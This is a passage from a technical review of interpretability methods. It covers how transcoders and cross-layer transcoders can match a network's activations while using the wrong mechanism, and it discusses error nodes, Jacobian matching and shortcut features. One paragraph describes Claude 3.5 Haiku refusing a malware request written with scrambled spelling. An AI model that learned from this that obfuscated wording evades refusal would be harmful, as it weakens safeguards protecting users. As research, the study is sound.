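A replacement with the wrong mechanism can easily get a perfect score. Suppose the original again computes $|x|$ and the replacement computes $3\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$. At $x = 3$ both give 3, so the error is zero and both scores are 1. At $x = 4$ the original gives 4 and the replacement gives 6. Averaging scores over many prompts would expose this replacement, because it has large errors on most other inputs, but it would not expose every replacement with the wrong mechanism. The cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues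 trained on their two-layer network reproduced the network's activations perfectly while using no features in the second layer. Its graphs would have no error and every score would be 1, even though all the graphs would omit the network's second step.

The Neuronpedia follow-up found that replacement scores track reconstruction error closely among transcoders of the same design, but that the relationship differs from one design to another. It tested skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output alongside the sparse features. In GPT-2, these had lower reconstruction error than plain PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally no better. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the map contributes counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that comes from earlier features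 counts toward the replacement score.

### What the error terms contain

In some graphs, error nodes clearly hold most of what a researcher wants to find, not just noise. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-searching malware, written with scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal are active on the first tokens of the model's reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The local replacement model reproduces Haiku's output exactly, but the graph can't show how Haiku recognized the request.

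The prompt is very unlike ordinary text, so it isn't surprising that the transcoder predicts the MLPs badly on it. But the problem also occurs on more ordinary prompts. The Neuronpedia follow-up lists it among the method's main limitations, because error nodes are "simply too prevalent" in many graphs for the important circuits to be traced. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also warn, in their paper on the open library *circuit-tracer*, that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the flow starts at error nodes.

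Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model knows. If this were the only cause, larger dictionaries would eventually remove the error. The most detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct an activation, whereas transcoders predict an MLP's output, so it applies to transcoders only with caution. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance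 in the error's squared length.

The map learned more than the SAEs' tendency to shrink activations. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the map had learned only this shrinkage, its predicted errors would point in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

If part of the error is a linear function $Mx$ of the activation $x$, then changing the activation by $\delta$ changes that part by $M\delta$. A local model with frozen error nodes holds the error constant, so it misses this change. Transcoder errors probably have such a linear part, because adding a linear map to a PLT lowers its reconstruction error.

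In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the nonlinear part of the error, which the linear map could not predict, stayed roughly constant across a wide range of SAE widths at a fixed sparsity, while the linear part shrank. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Using a better method to choose which features to activate, with the dictionary unchanged, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues suggest that this part may not consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn.

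Their direct test of that idea gave a weaker result. They trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The first left about 54% of the variance unexplained and the second about 59%, and the first SAE's features were about five percentage points more interpretable by an automated measure. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and both SAEs did poorly. At other layers the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as SAEs grew, so larger SAEs may still help there.

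Both parts affect what the network does. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy came back. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. Earlier experiments that they review found that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same length, but the difference disappeared when researchers took the random changes along the direction between two real activations. This suggests that the network is more sensitive in directions along which its activations normally vary, and that the errors themselves are not peculiar.

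An error node in an attribution graph has no incoming edges, even though earlier layers of the original network produced the error it holds. Engels and colleagues tried to find out where such errors come from by predicting the error of one layer-20 SAE from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into it. This explained up to about 10% of the error. Some of the missing edges can therefore be traced to features that researchers already have, but about nine-tenths of the error in that test still had no known source.

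## A wrong mechanism inside one layer, and what the Jacobian shows

In Olah's example of a transcoder that memorizes one input, the network is small enough that the right mechanism is known exactly. Comparing the layer's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) with the transcoder's shows that the transcoder uses the wrong mechanism.

### A layer that takes absolute values

The original layer replaces every number in its input with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons for each coordinate:

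$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i = -0.4$, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each neuron depends on at most one coordinate. The training inputs are sparse. Each coordinate is a random number between −1 and 1 with a fixed probability, called the density, and is otherwise zero.

A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons, so it had enough features and training to find the right mechanism. Olah used the tanh sparsity penalty because transcoders with spare features tended to learn duplicates under a plain penalty on the sum of activations.

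He then changed the training data and left the layer alone. A fixed share of the inputs became one repeated point,

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots).$$

The layer handles $p$ like any other input, with three neurons each passing on a 1. But the transcoder learned a new feature, which adds

$$p\,\text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $s$ sets the size of the encoder and $b$ is a threshold. The feature fires on $p$, stays off for nearly everything else, and writes $p$. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. Language models very likely memorize some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder for such a model should have datapoint features too. In the toy model the feature is wrong because the layer has memorized nothing.

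When $p$ made up 5% of the inputs, the features for the first three coordinates were still present, but their encoders had rotated so that the features no longer fired on $p$. If they had still fired, they would have added a second copy of $p$ to the output.

Suppose the feature for the first coordinate has encoder (1, −0.6, −0.6) instead of (1, 0, 0), and the other two change in the same way. On (0.8, 0, 0), the first feature still gives 0.8 and the others stay off. On (1, 1, 1), each feature receives 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 and stays off, so the datapoint feature produces the whole output. But on (1, 1, 0), the three features give (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0). In this made-up example, the transcoder handles $p$ with fewer features by getting other inputs wrong.

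### Why sparsity rewards memorizing

Under the tanh penalty, each strongly active feature costs about $\lambda$, the sparsity coefficient. The right mechanism needs three active features on $p$ and so costs $3\lambda$. A single datapoint feature costs $\lambda$. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the training inputs, memorizing it saves on average

$$2\lambda r$$

per input. At 5% repetition, that is $0.1\lambda$. The feature costs almost nothing on other inputs because it rarely fires on them. With $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, it fires only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which at a density of 0.1 happens on about one random input in 48,000.

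Memorizing is a net benefit when this saving exceeds the harm that the rotated features do elsewhere. If that harm is roughly fixed, the outcome should depend on the product of $\lambda$ and $r$. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product did control whether datapoint features formed.

To detect them, he measured how much better a feature explains $p$ as a whole than it explains any one of the three coordinates. If $f(p)$ is what the feature adds to the output at $p$, $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ is the unit vector for coordinate $j$, the measure is

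$$m = \text{ReLU}\Big(f(p)\cdot\hat{p} - \max_{j\le 3} f(p)\cdot e_j\Big).$$

A feature that writes $p$ scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 = 0.73$. One that writes only (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative and negative values count as zero. The transcoder's memorization score is the sum of its features' scores, a measure Olah calls crude but a useful start.

The toy model shows that datapoint features can form, but not how often they do in practice. A single passage would rarely make up 5% of the text used to train a language model's transcoder. But short phrases recur much more often, and a large dictionary has room for many features that each respond to one phrase.

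### Comparing Jacobians at the memorized point

The difference is easiest to see with three coordinates, where $p = (1, 1, 1)$ and the datapoint feature is $p\,\text{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2)$. At $x = p$, the activation is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the feature reproduces the output exactly.

| Input | Original layer | Datapoint feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
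| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 raises only the first output of the original, but all three outputs of the feature. The Jacobians at $p$ describe this for every small change at once:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = pp^{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output depends only on its own input in the original, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. An attribution graph for $p$ would have no error nodes and would wrongly show the second and third coordinates as causes of the first output.

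The squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix, measures the size of the gap. The two Jacobians agree on the diagonal and differ by 1 in each of the other six entries, so

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = 6.$$

Other values of $s$ and $b$ also reproduce $p$ if $3s - b = 1$. The gap is then $3 - 6s + 9s^2$, and the feature fires only when the coordinates add up to more than $3 - 1/s$. With $s = 10$, the sum has to exceed 2.9 and the gap is 843. A feature that singles out $p$ more narrowly therefore has a larger gap. The smallest possible gap is 2, at $s = 1/3$ and $b = 0$, but that feature fires whenever the sum is positive, so it isn't really memorizing $p$.

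There is also a more general reason to compare Jacobians. The obvious place to look for a layer's mechanism is its weights, but the same mechanism can have many different sets of weights. Reordering the neurons changes nothing, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian at an input $x$ is

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active at}\ x} w_{\text{out},i}\,w_{\text{in},i}^{T},$$

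where $w_{\text{in},i}$ and $w_{\text{out},i}$ are the weights by which neuron $i$ reads and writes. Reordering and rescaling leave every term of this sum unchanged. Comparing $J(x)$ across many inputs also shows which neurons are active together. One input isn't enough, because at $p$ the absolute-value layer has the same Jacobian as a layer that simply copies its input. The two differ only when some coordinate is negative.

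### Training the transcoder to match the Jacobian

The standard training objective, as Dunefsky and colleagues defined it, has no term for derivatives. Olah added one. With $\beta$ setting its strength, the penalty at each input is

$$\beta\,\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

In the three-coordinate example, the datapoint feature reduces the sparsity penalty by $2\lambda$ each time $p$ appears, but it now adds $6\beta$ to the loss. If nothing else changed, the feature would raise the total loss once $\beta$ exceeded $\lambda/3$. Repeating $p$ more often wouldn't change this threshold, because each appearance contributes both terms.

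Calculating full Jacobians during training would be very expensive. Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, so the Jacobian of one of its MLPs has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah's cheaper method multiplies each Jacobian by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. If the components of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2 = \|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

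Automatic differentiation can compute these products without building either matrix. Other kinds of random vector also work if a constant factor corrects for their length.

The example is small enough to check by hand, using the eight vectors whose components are all 1 or −1. The difference between the Jacobians turns $v$ into $v - (p\cdot v)\,p$. For $v = (1, 1, 1)$, this is (−2, −2, −2), with squared length 12. For $v = (1, 1, -1)$, it is (0, 0, −2), with squared length 4. Two of the eight vectors have all signs equal and six have one odd sign, so the average is

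$$\frac{2\times 12 + 6\times 4}{8} = 6.$$

A single random vector gives 12 or 4, never 6, so each estimate is noisy. The noise averages out over many training steps.

With the penalty, the memorization score fell sharply and the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for the three coordinates in $p$ remained slightly rotated, so their encoders still mixed in coordinates that the layer's neurons do not use. This is a large improvement, but the problem was chosen to have one known fault.

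If matching worked perfectly, it would also correct the local replacement model's slope within that layer, though the model could still be wrong about larger changes.

### How a transcoder could match the wrong thing

A transcoder can match a derivative without learning the mechanism that produces it. Suppose the original layer outputs $x$ near $x = 1$, while the transcoder outputs a constant 1. The transcoder's slope is 0 and should be 1. Adding the feature $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.99)$ corrects the slope at $x = 1$ and changes the output there by only 0.01. At $x = 0.9$ the feature is off, and the transcoder still outputs 1 instead of 0.9. Researchers who study adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network fail, call a related problem gradient masking.

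A penalty on the sum of activations adds only $0.01\lambda$ to the loss for this feature, compared with $\lambda$ for the correct feature $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Large weights with very negative biases can change the slope even more for the same small activation. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps significantly, because it comes closer to penalizing every active feature equally. How much it helps should depend on the constant $c$ inside the tanh. For an activation of 0.01 and a decoder of length 1, the penalty is $0.04\lambda$ when $c = 4$ and $0.76\lambda$ when $c = 100$.

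He also suggests penalizing the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder times the length of its decoder. In this example, the penalty would no longer favor the masking feature, since it and the faithful feature each contribute 1.

Another objection is that matching the Jacobian exactly may be undesirable. Suppose a network in superposition spreads one active feature over ten neurons. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value (the factor by which the matrix stretches one direction) for that feature, and nine small ones for other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce that interference as well as the active feature.

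So researchers don't know what score a faithful transcoder should get. A large mismatch could come from a wrong mechanism, from superposition that the transcoder rightly ignores, or both. The toy layer avoids this problem because each of its neurons handles one coordinate.

### What Jacobian comparisons show in language models

Researchers have compared Jacobians on real language models using cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as one long vector:

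$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}.$$

The similarity score is 1 when the two Jacobians are the same up to a positive factor and 0 when they have nothing in common. Each active transcoder feature adds one outer product to the transcoder's Jacobian, so the rank of that Jacobian (the number of independent directions it can act on) can't exceed the number of active features. In the three-coordinate example, the original layer's Jacobian has rank 3, and no single feature can score above 0.58. The datapoint feature reaches this maximum, but so does a feature that correctly copies one of the layer's three active neurons. A good score for a given sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are correct.

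*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Jacobians on Anthropic's 18-layer model. Its alternative to a transcoder replaces the MLP with a set of matrices, only a few of which are active on any token. Each active matrix transforms the whole input instead of writing a fixed vector, as a transcoder feature does. At the same L0, these mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders.

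Lindsey and colleagues point out that the rank limit could explain much of that advantage, because one active matrix can have a high rank. They also found that Jacobian similarity appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. This is more worrying for transcoders, because the rank limit at a fixed L0 doesn't depend on dictionary size and so would not explain the decline.

The decline may occur because larger transcoders learn more features for special cases. For addition, the same researchers describe transcoder features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other work suggests that networks represent numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. A lookup-table feature would resemble a datapoint feature because it matches a particular result without capturing the general rule. But the update is preliminary, and the Jacobian test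 doesn't identify which features caused the decline.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the comparison for groups of features in Gemma 3. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it closely resembles a single MLP neuron. In the Jacobian test, this meant that its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron. Each of Gemma's neurons multiplies two values computed from the input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the two signs as separate units.

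At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched that score, while the other features, which account for more than a third of feature activations there, reached only about 0.05 alone. The results were similar in the late layers of all six transcoders tested, on models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, although the other features did somewhat better in the last few layers.

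The 0.3 is less alarming than it looks, because a perfect score was never possible. A transcoder at layer 22 had about 47 active features per token in a 2,560-dimensional stream. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian from largest to smallest, the best score that any matrix of rank $k$ can get is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}.$$

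For a fairer comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features. These neurons have the same rank limit as the transcoder, but in late layers they scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher. They also came most of the way to the best score possible under that limit. So the rank limit explains why we shouldn't expect a score near 1, but not why transcoders score lower than an equal number of neurons.

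The comparison favours features that copy single neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons and such a feature is almost certain to match part of it. But a feature that correctly described several neurons working together should also match part of it. The very low score of the other features suggests that most of them don't describe how the layer responds to small changes, though some of the mismatch could be the blur that Olah expects from superposition.

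Some of those features are still easy to interpret. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the single feature from the first six layers that best detected each pair. In 75.6% of cases, the text that activated the feature most contained the pair, compared with 0% for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. Even a clearly labeled feature for a frequent word pair could be a datapoint feature, learned because training favors one active unit over several, or it could reflect something the layer computes.

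Addition provides some evidence that doesn't rely on derivatives. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Among the transcoder features that write to the same part of the output, only those matching these neurons had strong causal effects, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This supports the view that neuron features carry the mechanism, at least for one task. The Jacobian scores reflect only the effects of very small changes, and they depend on how researchers scale the activations. For Gemma 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski undid the scaling of a normalization step. Without this correction, fewer than ten neurons or features would have dominated the similarity at many layers.

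### Matching is still untested on language-model transcoders

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model's transcoders with Olah's matching penalty. Existing experiments use the Jacobian to evaluate transcoders after training. It is unknown whether the penalty would raise their scores, and whether that would make circuits more accurate.

Compute alone probably doesn't explain the gap. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Jacobians while training on language models, but to make the connections between features sparse rather than to train a substitute for the MLP. The method trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalizes the Jacobian between their features so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. According to the announcement *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, training such a pair takes only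 about twice as long as training one standard SAE, even though it calculates Jacobians at every step. Matching a transcoder's full Jacobian is a different calculation, so this figure shows only that derivative penalties can be practical to compute.

Skip transcoders avoid the rank limit without a new penalty by including an extra linear map, which adds a matrix that can have any rank to the Jacobian. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that the map did not make features less interpretable. But the added matrix is the same for every input, so it can't match changes in the original's Jacobian. In the absolute-value layer, the Jacobian is the identity matrix at $p$ and minus the identity at $-p$, and the single matrix closest to both is zero.

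## Cross-layer features that skip intermediate steps

Like a per-layer transcoder (PLT), a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can misrepresent how a layer computes its output, but it can also misrepresent which layers do the computation. A CLT can contain shortcut features, which read at an early layer and write a later layer's result directly. The CLT then matches the activations of every layer but leaves out a step that the original network takes. It's hard to tell whether a CLT has skipped a step or merged a concept that persists across layers, as CLTs are meant to do.

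### Building, amplifying and transforming

Take two MLPs in a row, and leave out attention and normalization. If $x$ is the residual stream that the first one reads, their outputs are

$$y^1 = f_1(x), \qquad y^2 = f_2(x + y^1).$$

In cross-layer superposition, the second MLP barely depends on the first MLP's output $y^1$, so $f_2(x + y^1) \approx f_2(x)$. In a multi-step circuit, the second MLP reads an intermediate result in $y^1$ and uses it to compute something new.

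A CLT can describe both cases in the same way. Since $y^1$ depends only on $x$, so does $y^2$:

$$y^2 = f_2(x + f_1(x)) = h(x).$$

A feature in the first layer reads $x$, so it can approximate $h$ without going through $y^1$. The reconstruction loss compares predicted outputs with true ones, so it's equally low whether or not the replacement model goes through $y^1$.

There is also a case in between, where the second layer reads a concept and strengthens it. Suppose that layer 1 reads the token "Copenhagen" and writes 0.5 in a direction that stands for the city. Layer 2 might do any of the following:

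| Role of layer 2 | Layer 2 writes | Layer 2 writes if layer 1's output is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the same concept from the token | 0.5 Copenhagen | 0.5 Copenhagen |
| Amplifies what layer 1 wrote | 0.5 Copenhagen | nothing |
| Derives the country from the city | 0.5 Denmark | nothing |

A single CLT feature in layer 1, with a separate decoder for each layer, can reproduce every row. This feature describes the first row correctly. In the second row, it leaves out a dependence, but the label "Copenhagen" is still right at both layers. In the third row, it does not show the step from city to country.

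Lange and colleagues, who first showed that CLTs can skip steps, take it as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit if the first layer writes in a direction largely orthogonal to the later result. "Unambiguous" is too strong, because a feature's direction can change between layers without any new concept being computed. Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reads and writes at many layers, to study an 18-layer model. The directions of most features drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where the features stayed strong, and MLPs appeared to relay many features along a new direction without otherwise changing them. A layer that only re-encodes "Copenhagen" in a new direction would therefore look like a layer that computes a new concept. Better evidence is that the later layer combines the earlier result with something else, or that the network fails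 when a researcher stops the later layer from reading the earlier result, although the network would also fail if the later layer only amplified that result.

### Seven Copenhagen features in one chain

In the graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT merged a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The chain may only have been amplifying the concept, which a network has to keep doing so that later layers can read it. In many models the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer model. Normalization scales the stream back down, so a concept that one layer writes at a fixed strength becomes weaker for later layers. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, the concept would fall to 39% of its initial relative strength after ten layers.

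Merging the chain makes the graph shorter and easier to trace. A PLT graph needs a feature for every link, and a single missing link cuts the path back to the input. If each of the seven links independently had a 90% chance of having a suitable feature in the dictionary, all seven features would be present only 48% of the time.

The average path, weighted by influence on the output, passes through about 1.3 features in the CLT graph (2.3 edges) and 2.7 in the PLT graph (3.7 edges). The averages don't show whether the features missing from the CLT paths were repeated copies or separate steps.

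Some of the features that the CLT merges may have been separate steps, because the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The CLT's merged feature can't show such a loop. Its activation is computed at layer 1, before any Denmark feature exists, and determines its contribution to all later layers. If the loop is real, weakening Denmark halfway through the original network would also weaken the Copenhagen signal in later layers. In the CLT, the layer-1 feature's contribution would stay the same. The graphs alone can't establish whether the original network has the loop.

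### A network with two known steps

To remove that uncertainty, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has a residual stream and two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

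$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Neurons $e$ and $f$ cover the two ways in which $a$ and $b$ can differ, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has one neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The inputs (1, −1, −1, 1) make the whole expression true, and (1, −1, 1, 1) make it false because $c$ and $d$ are equal.

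| Neuron | True case: (1, −1, −1, 1) | False case: (1, −1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| $f$ | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| $g$ | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| $h$ | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| $i$ | ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 0 |

Each of the nine values, $a$ to $i$, has its own direction in the residual stream. The neuron $i$ combines two intermediate results and doesn't amplify anything that layer 0 wrote. Without it, nothing writes to the output direction, so the circuit is multi-step by any definition.

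Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. These eight features act as a lookup table with $i$ as one of its columns. Four of them each correspond to one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final result together. The other four each detect that one XOR is false and cancel output that shouldn't be there. One feature is active on a true input, and two or three are active on a false input.

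PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept the second step. Their layer-1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the expression was true. A PLT could have ignored these intermediate values and looked up the answer from the inputs $a$ to $d$, which are still in the stream when layer 1 reads it.

For the true case above, the PLT graph would run from $a$ and $b$ to $e$, from $c$ and $d$ to $h$, and from $e$ and $h$ to $i$. The CLT graph would run from the four inputs to one feature and from that feature to the output.

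### Objections to the small network

As one commenter on the post suggested, a single layer is enough for this function. The neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

gives 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, because the sum before subtracting 3 is then 4. For every other input the sum is at most 2, so the neuron stays off. Three more neurons with other signs cover the remaining true combinations. The shortcut is possible because such a solution exists, but the original network doesn't use it.

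The small number of inputs is a more serious limitation, which Lange and colleagues acknowledge. A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be infeasible for a language model. If we extend the function to $n$ pairs and require the two values in every pair to differ, a two-step network needs $2n$ neurons in the first layer and one in the second. A lookup table with one feature for each true combination needs $2^n$ features. For two pairs this is 5 neurons against 4 features, but for ten pairs it is 21 against 1,024, and for twenty it is 41 against more than a million.

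This growth rules out a complete lookup table for any complex computation, but a CLT can get a low training loss by storing only the combinations that are common in its training text, and large CLTs have millions of features available for this. We should therefore expect shortcuts mostly on frequent phrases and standard facts, and something closer to the network's real steps elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly.

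### Why extra decoders cost so little

According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the standard sparsity penalties push CLTs toward shortcuts. The argument rests on the combined decoder length in the penalty. For a feature with two decoders of length 1, that length is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41,$$

whereas two features with one such decoder each have a total length of 2. The tanh in the penalty increases the discount. With $c = 1$ and activations of 1, the costs in units of $\lambda$ are

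$$\tanh(\sqrt{2}) = 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\tanh(1) = 1.52.$$

The discount grows with the number of layers:

| Layers written to | Length for one feature | Penalty for one feature | Penalty for separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 7.62 |

Once a feature is active, its second decoder adds 0.13 to the penalty, while a new feature in the later layer adds 0.76. With $c = 4$, the second decoder adds less than 0.001. TopK CLTs have no penalty and instead limit the number of active features, so extra decoders don't count toward the limit.

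The penalty could have been defined without the square root. For their earlier crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues summed the lengths of each feature's decoders across layers, so two unit decoders added 2 to the penalty whether they belonged to one feature or two. (That penalty had no tanh.) They noted that using the combined length instead would give a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, and Anthropic's CLTs later used the combined length. The change made sense for the goal of describing the whole network with as few active features as possible, but leaving out intermediate steps also serves that goal.

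This argument for shortcuts applies only when the early feature already determines the later result. In the Boolean network, $e$ does not determine $i$. When $e$ is 1, $i$ is 1 for two of the four possible combinations of $c$ and $d$ and 0 for the other two, so an extra decoder on $e$ would be wrong half the time. To write $i$ from layer 0, the CLT had to learn features for whole input combinations. Shortcuts therefore need more specific features, which take up space in the dictionary but don't increase the number active at once. The same pressure to keep few features active led Olah's single-layer transcoder to memorize a repeated input.

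The Boolean experiment shows that a CLT can skip a step, but it is weaker evidence that the sparsity penalty causes the skipping. Averaged over all 16 inputs, the original network has 1.25 active neurons across both layers. A transcoder that copied them one by one, with a bias to supply the average output, would have the same L0. The CLT that skipped layer 1 had an L0 of about 2, so it was less sparse than a faithful copy would have been. A sparser shortcut was possible. Twelve of the inputs activate at least one neuron, and a CLT with a separate layer-0 feature for each of them would have an L0 of 12/16 = 0.75. Training found neither this lookup table nor the faithful copy. The claim that the penalty causes the skipping therefore rests mostly on the argument that skipping steps can lower the penalty.

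### Where CLTs put their active features

If early features do extra work, a CLT should have more active features in early layers than in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with an average of about 12 to 15 active in each layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, on a loss summed over all layers, so that any pattern in the network's own activations would show up in the PLTs too.

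In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers were especially sparse. The PLTs had a similar number of active features at every layer, so the imbalance probably doesn't come from the activations themselves.

A CLT that merged persistent concepts correctly would also have fewer active features in later layers, because each concept needs a feature only where it first appears. Suppose ten concepts are present from layer 0 on, and each later layer adds two more. A perfectly faithful CLT would have ten active features in layer 0 and two in each later layer. PLTs that had to write every concept again at each layer would have at least ten in each. The prediction about L0 is correct, but it follows from CLTs working as intended as well as from shortcuts.

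*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different distribution from a larger experiment, which trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. The method allows 360 active features per token, an average of 10 per layer, and training determines how many each layer gets.

| Layer | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 (the highest) | 14.36 |
| 36 (the last) | 0.90 |

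The number of features per layer peaked in the middle of the network, where MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct. When features were divided equally among layers, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features a layer received correlated at 0.85 with how hard it was to reconstruct. A standard JumpReLU CLT, the type Lange and colleagues used, distributed features less evenly, from 1.35 to 28.49 per layer, but it also peaked at layer 16.

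The early layers did receive more features than their difficulty would suggest, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the lightly penalized decoders that Lange and colleagues described. They give the same explanation for the scarcity of features in the last layers, because features from earlier layers partly reconstruct those layers' outputs. This model also has an early bias, but it's moderate, and most of the active features are not in the first layers. Part of the bias may also come from how the new method selects features. It ranks them by activation times combined decoder length, which favors features that write to many layers.

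### Attribution concentrated in two layers

Counting active features doesn't show which ones matter for the output. For that, Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using one publicly available CLT and one set of PLTs. The prompts were equal parts memorized text, hand-written examples and random sentences from the internet. (They give the number of prompts as 60 in the text and 45 in a caption.) For each graph they took the positive edges and calculated the share that comes from features up to layer $n$:

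$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}.$$

$E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$.

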